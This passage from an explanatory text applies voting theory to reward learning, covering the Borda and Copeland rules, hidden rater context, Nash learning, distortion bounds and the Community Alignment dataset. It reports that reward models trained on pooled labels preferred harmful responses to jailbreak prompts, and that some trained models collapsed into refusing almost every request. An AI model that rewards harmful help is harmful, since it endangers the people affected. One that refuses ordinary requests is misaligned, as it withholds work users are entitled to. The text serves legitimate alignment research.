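| Response | Benefit to 60% of raters | Benefit to 30% | Benefit to 10% | Average | Borda count |
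|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Solid | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Plain | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The distinctive answer has the highest average benefit and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The solid answer still comes first under the Borda count because it beats the plain answer by 90 to 10.

One way to understand this result is to convert each person's benefits into percentile ranks among the candidate responses. The Borda count is the average of these ranks, so someone who would gain 10,000 from their favourite response has no more influence than someone who would gain 10.

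Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over intense support, which is the main argument in its favour. In the table, the solid answer is nobody's last choice, while the distinctive one is the last choice of 40% of raters. A company with one model for millions of users might reasonably prefer the solid answer. The usual objection is that the rule favours bland responses over ones that some people love and others dislike. The argument for it also applies only when a compromise is available. When the only options are to mention the grant or leave it out, the Borda count is the same as majority rule. Its results can also depend on which other responses are in the comparison set, including near-duplicates.

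Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these majority labels changes the ranking from Borda to Copeland, which orders responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. The distinctive answer then ranks first because it wins both of its contests.

The Copeland rule does not help the low-income students. The 80% majority against the grant becomes a label of 100%, and the fitted difference falls from −1.39 towards minus infinity, limited only by any constraint on the scores. A majority of 51% would have the same effect. Taking a majority vote first, even to clean the data, changes the aggregation rule and deletes the record of how divided people were.

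A developer could make this choice deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict $p(a,b)$ for any pair contains enough information to apply either rule afterwards. However, among the many voting rules that award points for each place in a voter's ranking, the Borda count is essentially the only one that can be calculated from pairwise percentages.

### Why a rater might misreport

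The Borda count gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. Suppose that 60 raters prefer the candid response to the tired user, 40 prefer the reassuring one, and everyone ranks a third, garbled response last. If they all answer honestly, the candid response wins with a Borda count of 0.70 against 0.63. If the 40 instead claim that the garbled response is better than the candid one, the candid response falls to 0.57, while the reassuring one stays at 0.63 and wins. In this example, the lie changes the winner whenever the honest majority is smaller than two thirds.

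Voting theorists have long known that people can sway a result by misreporting their preferences, and the theorem extends this problem to reward models. How much it matters depends on who is rating. A contractor who sees only scattered pairs and doesn't know how others will choose has little to gain from misreporting. Users who rate a chatbot they will keep using have more reason to try it, particularly if they can coordinate. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test whether real raters behave this way.

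### Hiding the criterion

To test the effect of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's data, starting from Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. The context was not really hidden in their first attempt because, as Bai and colleagues had suspected, the reward models could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer indicated the criterion. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same criterion as the original rater, the two agreed 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their raters.

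The test used 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt had one safe response and one harmful one, and the researchers counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness labels 3.7% of the time, and the pooled model 25.1% of the time.

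The helpfulness model agreed with human raters 72.6% of the time about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful. The pooled model agreed 68.2% of the time, and the harmlessness model 49.5%, which is no better than chance.

The theorem helps explain the middle figure. If a share $w$ of the labels for a prompt concern helpfulness, the pooled Borda count is

$$B(a) = w\,B_{\text{help}}(a) + (1-w)\,B_{\text{harm}}(a).$$

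When helpfulness and harmlessness labels are pooled, their proportions act as weights in the trade-off between the two. Suppose a harmful response beats a refusal in 90% of helpfulness judgments and 5% of harmlessness judgments. With equal numbers of each, the harmful response wins 47.5% of the time overall, so the refusal scores higher. If 73% of the labels concern helpfulness, as in Anthropic's full dataset, the harmful response wins 67% of the time and scores higher. These weights can result from how many conversations of each kind the raters happened to complete, without anyone choosing them.

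In Anthropic's original data the effect should be weaker, because the prompts reveal so much about the criterion. When Bai and colleagues weighted the harmlessness comparisons ten times as heavily during training, the smallest reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, but the largest lost only 1.5%. This fits the idea that larger models are better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. The 25.1% therefore shows what can happen when the criterion is hidden, and does not measure Anthropic's own reward model. The experiment that produced that figure also did not train a chatbot on the scores.

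### Predicting a range of scores

A developer who knows which criterion each rater used can train two reward models and choose the weight between them openly. Often the developer doesn't know, for example when raters interpret the same instruction differently. For these cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response.

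In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu(a)$ and a spread $s(a)$, which define a normal distribution. The loss when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction inside grows when the means are far apart and shrinks when the spreads are large. A response that wins and loses unpredictably, even against much better or much worse ones, will get a large spread. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread stands for disagreement caused by hidden context, so more data would not make it disappear.

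The method also provides a summary of how much hidden context a dataset contains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that the text of the prompt and response accounts for all the variation in scores. The first version of the model gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the pooled data. The lower pooled value shows that the model detected the mixture, even though its input didn't indicate that the data were mixed. The second version gave lower values for all three (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so the measure is better for comparing datasets under one version than for judging a single dataset.

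A range of scores also makes it possible to use a risk-averse reward, which replaces the mean with a point near the bottom of the range, here the 1st percentile. For a normal distribution, that is about $\mu - 2.33s$. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.5, because the two criteria disagree about it, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The harmful response has the higher mean, but its risk-averse reward is −2.5, compared with −0.7 for the refusal.

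| Reward model trained on pooled data | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers also used the cautious score. When responses were scored by the mean of the predicted distribution, both versions preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary reward model did. With the cautious score, the better version preferred 25 of 187 harmful responses (13%), compared with 47 (25%) for the ordinary model, and lost two percentage points of helpfulness accuracy. Its rate was still much higher than the 3.7% achieved with harmlessness labels alone.

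Scoring responses cautiously is itself a value judgment. It works against jailbreaks because a response that one criterion strongly rejects should lose. But students also disagree about the grant information, and cautious scoring would probably push it down further. Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest having people inspect the responses with the largest spreads before a model is released. That would suit the grant case better, since someone could notice which students were on each side.

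### What survives where raters agree

If every rater prefers one option to another, the pooled reward ranks them in that order. Lin and Brown (2026) prove this in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, under the same idealisations as the Borda theorem. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then every option a rater ranks below $b$ also ranks below $a$, so $a$ must have the higher Borda count. So if people want different things but all consider safety more important than any of them, the pooled reward will rank every safe option above every unsafe one.

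Where people disagree, a large enough group can settle the entire ranking. With $n$ options, Lin and Brown show that this is certain to happen once the group's share of the data exceeds

$$\frac{n-1}{n+m},$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of options that the group places between any two on which people disagree. With three options and $m = 0$, the threshold is two thirds. With a hundred options it would be 99%, but a smaller group can still pull the scores its way. Lin and Brown simulated robots whose raters all wanted them to stay within safety limits but disagreed about how they should move. One group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, and it also gave too much reward to the movements that the largest group preferred.

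This bias is a problem when developers reuse the pooled reward to keep a model safe on a new task. Giving it too little weight allows unsafe behaviour, and giving it too much makes the model pursue the majority's goals instead of the new task. Lin and Brown learned a separate way of behaving for each inferred type of rater and let the model combine these to do the new task. In a small test with language-style choices, this reduced the safety cost from 0.24 to zero, but the task reward fell from 0.95 to 0.75. The raters in all these experiments were simulated, and adding random errors to the raters' choices made safety worse.

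The guarantee does not cover the jailbreak prompts in the pooled Anthropic data. A rater who would never want a chatbot to help with a crime may still choose the response that helps when told to judge only helpfulness. The raters' shared objection to the harmful response is then missing from the helpfulness half of the data, and the reward model is trained on a disagreement that the instructions created.

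## Voting theory applied to reward learning: what a single score gets wrong

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers judge a voting rule partly by axioms, properties that any reasonable rule should have, and partly by how well off its choices leave the voters. Reward learning also turns many people's judgments into one ranking, so a growing number of researchers propose holding it to the same tests and redesigning it where it fails. Halpern and colleagues survey this work and describe some failures that would remain even with careful raters and unlimited data.

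### A unanimous preference that the reward reverses

The least demanding axiom is unanimity, also called Pareto optimality. It requires the reward to rank one response above another if every rater prefers the first. A pooled reward satisfies this axiom when each response can have its own score, because it then ranks responses by the Borda count. But a real reward model computes every score from one set of parameters, so correcting one score also changes others.

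Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this restriction can break unanimity. In their model, each response $y$ has a list of numerical features $\phi(y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y).$$

This corresponds to a reward model in which only the final layer is trained. Each rater also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, so the reward model could reproduce any single rater's ranking exactly. Even so, for the logistic loss and a wide family of similar losses, there are groups of raters who all prefer one response to another, but the best-fitting weights rank the two in the opposite order.

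For example, suppose responses differ only in detail and warmth. Every rater likes warmth, and 90% also like detail. The other 10% dislike detail more than they like warmth. The data contain three kinds of comparison.

| How the first response differs from the second | Raters who prefer the first | Gap in reward that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more detailed | 90% | 2.2 |
| Three units more detailed and one unit warmer | 90% | 2.2 |
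| One unit warmer | 100% | As large as possible |

To fit the top row, a unit of detail must be worth 2.2, so three units are worth 6.6. The total for the middle row must also be 2.2, so warmth must be worth −4.4. In fact, extra detail wins no extra votes because the same 10% of raters object each time. A single set of weights cannot represent two groups of people, so the next best way to match the numbers is to penalize warmth.

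Comparisons like the one in the bottom row counteract that penalty, but they have little effect if they are rare. If there is one of them for every 20 of each other kind, the loss is lowest when a unit of detail is worth 1.3 and a unit of warmth −1.2. The reward model then prefers the colder of two otherwise equal responses, which no rater wants. If the three kinds are equally common, warmth gets a positive weight.

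Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that more flexible reward models, built from polynomials of the features, can fail in the same way. They also found that a broad class of losses respects unanimity in the limit if the data cover the space of features uniformly, so changing the data can fix the failure without changing the training method. Adding warmth comparisons does roughly this in the example. Uniform coverage is harder to achieve in practice, because a language model has thousands of internal features and few of them have names.

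Ge and colleagues changed the aggregation rule instead. They proved that no linear rule based only on which response wins each pairwise majority vote can guarantee respect for unanimous preferences, so taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting is not enough. They therefore designed a rule that ranks responses by these majority votes while respecting every unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues accept that raters will seldom be perfectly unanimous, but they treat respect for unanimity as a minimum requirement because every standard voting rule meets it.

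### Copies of the same answer

Suppose five raters compare two answers, A and B. Three prefer A, so the fitted gap is 0.41 in A's favour. A developer then adds B′, a slightly worse copy of B. Everyone ranks B′ just below B, and the wins are now as follows.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| B′ | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

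B now has the highest Borda count and a fitted score about 0.3 above A's, although nobody has changed their mind about either answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same numbers, with colours in place of answers, to object to the Borda count.

This problem is likely with language models. Developers usually sample the responses for comparison from a model, and a model tends to give its most probable answer many times in slightly different words. The number of versions of an answer in the data then depends on how often the model generates it and how the developer filtered the samples.

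Adding copies of an answer can also make it lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, one distinctive, one solid and one plain. The solid answer wins with a Borda count of 0.60, against 0.57 for the distinctive one, mostly because it beats the plain one easily. If the data contain two more copies of the solid answer that raters cannot tell from the original, the solid answer's count falls to 0.56 because the plain answer makes up a smaller share of the competition, and the distinctive answer wins with 0.58.

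Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give each response a weight $w(y)$ according to how unusual it is. Imagine picking a random point in the space of possible responses and finding the nearest response in the dataset. The weight of a response is the chance that it is the nearest one, so copies share a weight that a lone response would have to itself. The loss then becomes

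$$-\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,p(y,y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $p(y,y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$ and the last term penalises extreme scores. The earlier argument about slopes shows that this loss ranks responses by a weighted Borda count, $\sum_c w(c)\,p(y,c)$. If the three versions of the solid answer share one third of the total weight, its count returns to 0.60 and it wins again.

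The proof assumes that raters treat nearly identical responses in nearly the same way. The five raters break this assumption when all of them prefer B to its near-copy, B′. Even if B and B′ share half of the total weight, B still beats A by 0.575 to 0.55. So the repair works for paraphrases that raters can barely distinguish but can fail when they all notice the same small flaw.

It also depends on a measure of similarity that somebody has to choose. "Take the tablets with alcohol" and "Never take the tablets with alcohol" have similar wording but opposite meanings. A blunt answer and a gentle one may carry the same information but differ in manner, which may be what raters care about. A developer who treats those two answers as copies is deciding how much manner should count.

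### Majorities that go in a circle

A group can have circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose the tired user could get a candid answer, a reassuring one, or a one-line referral to a doctor.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candid | Reassuring | Referral |
| 2 | Reassuring | Referral | Candid |
| 3 | Referral | Candid | Reassuring |

Two of the three raters prefer candid to reassuring, two prefer reassuring to referral, and two prefer referral to candid. This is called a Condorcet cycle. No single score can agree with all three majorities, because candid would have to score higher than reassuring, reassuring higher than referral, and referral higher than candid. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split on each pair, while the raters actually split 67–33.

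Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind. Leaving ties aside, some reward agrees with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. They then asked how common cycles are. With three responses, they drew the shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. For $n$ responses and at least three raters, they proved that the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least

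$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches certainty as the number of responses grows.

The result depends on how they model the raters. Each rater builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with chances proportional to fixed weights $\lambda$ within set limits. The chance that a rater places response $i$ above response $j$ is then $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so with unequal weights the whole population would have no cycles. The cycles come from polling a small panel about many responses, some of them nearly tied. More raters would remove most of these cycles, but would not remove a cycle from a population divided into thirds like the three raters above. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that such preferences occur.

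In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend standard practice. Developers usually collect one label per comparison, so one response in each pair gets 100% of the vote. A response's Borda count then equals the number of comparisons it wins, and a response that wins all of them ranks first, even if the labels contain cycles among the other responses. For datasets with several labels per pair, they recommend taking a majority vote on each pair first, which produces the Copeland rule.

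That defence shows that the reward agrees with the labels, which is weaker than showing that it agrees with the raters. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the candid answer to each of two rivals, and a different rater labels each pair. The candid answer wins both comparisons only 53% of the time, and against eight such rivals it wins all eight only 8% of the time. If one rater ranks every response to a prompt, as at OpenAI, the winner is whatever that rater liked best. Across many prompts, the network will again learn something closer to the proportion of raters who prefer each answer.

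### Does a richer reward model help?

A reward model can also miss a cycle if its features don't distinguish the responses involved. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss above that of a perfect predictor of raters' choices, into two parts. Embedding loss comes from responses that raters treat differently but the model's features don't distinguish. Agreement cost comes from preferences that the features capture but no single score can fit. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more cycles.

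In the three-response example, each response beats one of the others 67–33 and loses to the other by the same margin, so the majorities form a cycle. A model given only one of the two features cannot distinguish two of the responses, while a model given both can distinguish all three. Both models do best by scoring every response equally, which leaves them with the same excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison. This loss is all embedding loss for the one-feature model and all agreement cost for the two-feature model.

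Dong and colleagues conclude that a larger representation can be worse. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The decomposition alone cannot explain this. An unrestricted scoring layer could ignore the extra features, so with unlimited data its best total would never rise as the representation grew. The rise must come from something else, such as limited data or restrictions on the scoring layer. It is safer to conclude that once a model can distinguish the responses, making it larger won't settle a disagreement between people.

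### How much benefit a method can lose

Violating an axiom might harm people very little. Social choice theorists measure the harm using distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best average benefit any choice could have given people and the average benefit a method actually delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best possible average.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied this measure to reward learning. In their model, each person's benefit from a response, $u$, lies between 0 and 1, and that person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

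$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big).$$

The number $\eta$ measures how decisive people are. At $\eta = 5$, someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the best one 99.3% of the time.

Such noisy choices reveal only part of how much people care. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and one special response among many gives 20% of people a benefit of 1 and everyone else nothing. Each of the other responses gives those 20% nothing and the remaining 80% a benefit of 0.1. The special response has an average benefit of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. Yet it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the 20% almost always vote for it, while the 80% vote against it only somewhat more often than for it. Comparisons between the other responses also split 50–50. With one comparison per person, no method can find the special response except by luck, so the distortion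 is about 2.5.

By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per person no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when people are decisive. For standard reward learning with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, they placed the distortion between roughly $\eta$ (for large $\eta$) and $D(\eta)^2$. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since lowered the upper limit to $2D(\eta)$, which is tighter for decisive raters. The table uses whichever limit is lower.

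| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing the best response over the worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Without the drift penalty, standard reward learning is within about a factor of two of the best possible guarantee. Most of the loss comes from asking people only which response they prefer.

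### Nash learning: a contest between two policies

One alternative does reach the lower limit. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by researchers at Google DeepMind, never gives a response a score of its own. A preference model takes two responses and predicts how often raters would prefer one to the other. Training then treats the choice of a policy as a game in which two policies each write a response and the one whose response raters prefer wins. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

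$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In practice, the policy plays against versions of itself. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no drift penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that picks the winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities.

In the three-way cycle, each response beats the next by a margin of 67 to 33, or one third. Let the policy write the candid, reassuring and referral answers with probabilities $p_C$, $p_R$ and $p_F$. Its average margin must not be negative against an opponent who always writes the same answer:

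$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against candid:}\quad & \tfrac13(p_F - p_R) \ge 0,\\
\text{against reassuring:}\quad & \tfrac13(p_C - p_F) \ge 0,\\
\text{against referral:}\quad & \tfrac13(p_R - p_C) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Together these give $p_F \ge p_R \ge p_C \ge p_F$, so all three probabilities equal one third.

The result is less intuitive when the margins differ. If the candid answer beats the reassuring one by 90 to 10 and the other two contests are 60 to 40, the policy gives the referral two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth. The referral is most frequent because it loses only to the reassuring answer, which loses heavily to the candid one.

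The distortion guarantee has a short proof. Because the logistic curve lies below a suitable straight line, the chance that $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ satisfies

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\big(L\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi')\big), \qquad L = \tfrac14,\quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta},$$

where $U$ is average benefit. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the policy that is best for people on average. The left side is then at least zero, so the best policy's average benefit is at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's. That ratio equals $D(\eta)$, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee.

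Liu and colleagues present mixing responses as a way to preserve minority preferences. They proved that, without a drift penalty, a policy trained by Nash learning mixes responses only if no response beats every other by majority. Nash learning therefore protects minorities when majorities conflict with one another, but when one response beats all the others, the policy gives that response every time. Under Liu and colleagues' random model, such a response becomes rare as more responses are added. With only two responses and no tie, however, one always wins, so the tired user would always get the candid answer and the students would never hear about the grant.

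This method handles copied responses better. In the example with five raters, A beats both B and B′, so the policy always outputs A. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies never affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are.

### The drift penalty and data from another model

The two methods differ far more once training must keep the policy close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues compared each method with the best policy allowed to drift equally far. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, $D(\eta)$. For standard reward learning, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and has no limit if the developer chooses the comparison pairs in certain uneven ways.

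Their construction has three responses. In a version with $\eta = 5$, a majority of 97% values X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 3% values only Y. Z is by far the best response, but the starting model almost never writes it and the drift limit rules it out. That leaves X, with an average benefit of 0.19, and Y, with 0.03.

If asked directly, people would prefer X to Y 71% of the time. But suppose the developer samples Z 150 times as often as X or Y when collecting comparisons. Nearly all the evidence about X and Y then comes from comparisons with Z, which both usually lose. Y wins 3.6% of these comparisons because it has a few devoted supporters, and X wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores Y higher, and the policy moves to Y, which has less than a sixth of X's benefit. With $\eta = 10$ and suitably adjusted numbers, the loss can be about 500-fold.

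Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the fault lies in the mismatch between the data and the starting model. In the example, raters mostly judged a response that the starting model hardly ever produces. For a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, they prove that in a representative setting the distortion grows roughly as $\eta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the data distribution and the starting model's. If the comparisons come from the starting model itself, the distortion is at most a constant times $\eta$, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Their summary for general readers concludes that differences between users do not usually make RLHF fail.

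This reply fits developers who sample responses from the model they are about to train, which Xiao and colleagues describe as the usual procedure. It applies less well to those who train a new model on old public comparisons, as many have done with Anthropic's dataset. It also addresses only average benefit. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) reports that a drift penalty improves the set of axioms that Nash learning satisfies, while the Borda count still fails important ones.

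These guarantees all describe the population for which a method does worst, so a better guarantee does not show that Nash learning would serve actual users better. Some are also too loose to be useful in practice. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, considered people who report their rankings without error and whose benefits are weighted sums of $d$ features. The best guarantee in that setting grows as $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64, up to a constant, for a reward model with 4,096 internal features.

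Measured effects have been milder. Hiding the criterion behind each label lowered the helpfulness accuracy of Siththaranjan and colleagues' pooled reward model by only about four percentage points. Accuracy doesn't measure average benefit, though, so the two kinds of result can't be compared directly. Measuring distortion would require knowing how much each person gains from each response. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to state come closer to measuring that gain.

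### What a second question reveals

If the main limit is how little information a single choice carries, asking each rater for more should help. Suppose nobody in one group cares which of two responses they get, so everyone picks at random. In another group, half the people strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. One choice per person gives a 50–50 split in both groups. If each person answers two questions that pose the same choice, their answers match half the time in the indifferent group and nearly always in the divided one.

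Halpern and colleagues describe theorems by two research teams that formalise this idea. Two comparisons from each rater are enough to recover the whole mix of preference types in a population, while one comparison is not, under some conditions on the structure of preferences, such as each person's benefit being a weighted sum of known features. A developer who knows the mix can pursue goals other than the highest average benefit. For example, one response might be worth 2 to everyone, and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits together favours the first response.

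The conditions matter. In the population where 20% of people loved one special response, suppose each person compares it with two of the others and makes each choice independently. The special response wins both comparisons 31% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent, so the developer learns that people are divided. But a mirror-image population, in which 20% strongly dislike the special response and 80% mildly prefer it, also gives 31%. Adding a third comparison distinguishes the two populations, because the special response wins all three 24% of the time in the original population and 19% in the mirror image.

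The reward method must also take into account which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues showed that, however many comparisons each person makes, the lower limit on distortion still applies to any method that gives little weight to a response that loses every majority contest. Standard reward learning and Nash learning are both such methods, since they add up the answers pair by pair. To do better, a developer needs a record of which judgments came from the same rater, and published datasets such as HelpSteer2 leave it out.

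## The Community Alignment dataset, and rewards fitted to groups

Some newer datasets do record who made each judgment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes ratings from 1,500 people, including samples that match the British and American populations. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Raters received no guidelines about what makes a response good, so that their ratings would reflect their own views.

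Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe a further obstacle in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Raters can choose only among the responses they see, and language models tend to write responses that express similar values. For their dataset, Community Alignment, which Meta released, they generated the responses differently.

### How people's choices compare with models' answers

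Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited them to match each country's population. Each person read 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four responses to each. Three responses differed in the values they expressed, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta language model.

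Most prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and diversity. A traditional or survival response scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. A person's score on each dimension was the average score of the responses they chose.

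In every country, people's scores centred on the balanced point and spread widely around it. The five distributions looked very similar, so most of the disagreement on these prompts was within countries, which fitting a separate reward to each country would not capture.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced response. In English, almost every model scored towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model received on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

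That figure probably overstates the gap. The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time (the lowest rate was 35%, in India). When the researchers put those choices back, people's scores moved towards self-expression, although many people in each country stayed on the survival side. Leaving them out also makes individual scores noisy, so some of the wider spread among people is due to chance. An American who read 20 prompts would have only five or six choices left to cover both dimensions, whereas each model's score averages over all the relevant prompts.

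Counting what models write gives firmer evidence. The researchers drew four answers to each prompt from the same model. Averaged over models, the four included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time.

### A preference that no response expresses

Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Let the reward be a weighted sum of how comforting a response is and how much it refers to faith. The difference in reward between responses $a$ and $b$ is

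$$w_{\text{comfort}}\,\big(c_a-c_b\big)+w_{\text{faith}}\,\big(f_a-f_b\big).$$

If every response offered is secular, $f_a-f_b$ is always zero, so any value of $w_{\text{faith}}$ fits the data equally well, no matter how many people judge the responses or how honestly they choose.

Developers usually generate candidate answers by sampling them independently from a model. If each answer had a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four would include a traditional answer about 15% of the time, which matches the models' average. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

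Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They instruct a model to write four responses representing diverse values in a single output. The model generates each response with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating a value that has already appeared. Software then splits the output so that raters see four separate options. Although the instruction names no particular values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

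To test whether this helps a model learn, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate responses. A GPT-4o judge chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value. They trained Llama models on these choices and had the judge compare the trained models' answers with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the results for the larger Llama model after direct preference optimisation.

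| Value to learn | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Candidates from 21 models were little better than candidates from one, because the models resembled one another. The new candidates gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. In the exception, the smaller model received ten examples of survival-oriented answers in its prompt and no further training.

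Some of the gains after reinforcement learning may come from differences in training settings. Models trained on the older candidates tended to collapse into refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often gave them a stronger drift penalty, which also limits how far a model can move towards the chosen value. The table doesn't have this problem, because direct preference optimisation used the same settings with all three sets of candidates. But GPT-4o both chose the training responses and judged the results. The experiment shows that a consistent preference becomes learnable when the candidates differ along it, but not that the method brings out every preference people have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only these two dimensions.

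### What the dataset contains

Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. On the first turn of a conversation, raters saw a default response and three negatively correlated ones. On later turns, all four were negatively correlated. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing.

The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, so the dataset provides more evidence about each person. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, which shows how their opinions divide. Unlike InstructGPT's raters, these raters were told to use only their own opinions and to ignore what the company might value. In Coyne's terms, their judgments are evidence about a community's views.

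The sample does not fully represent that community. 77% of the American raters had a post-secondary qualification, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. Raters needed some English even to judge responses in Hindi or Portuguese, and people over 55 had trouble with the software. The researchers provide subsets, 2,215 people in all, that roughly match each country's population on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

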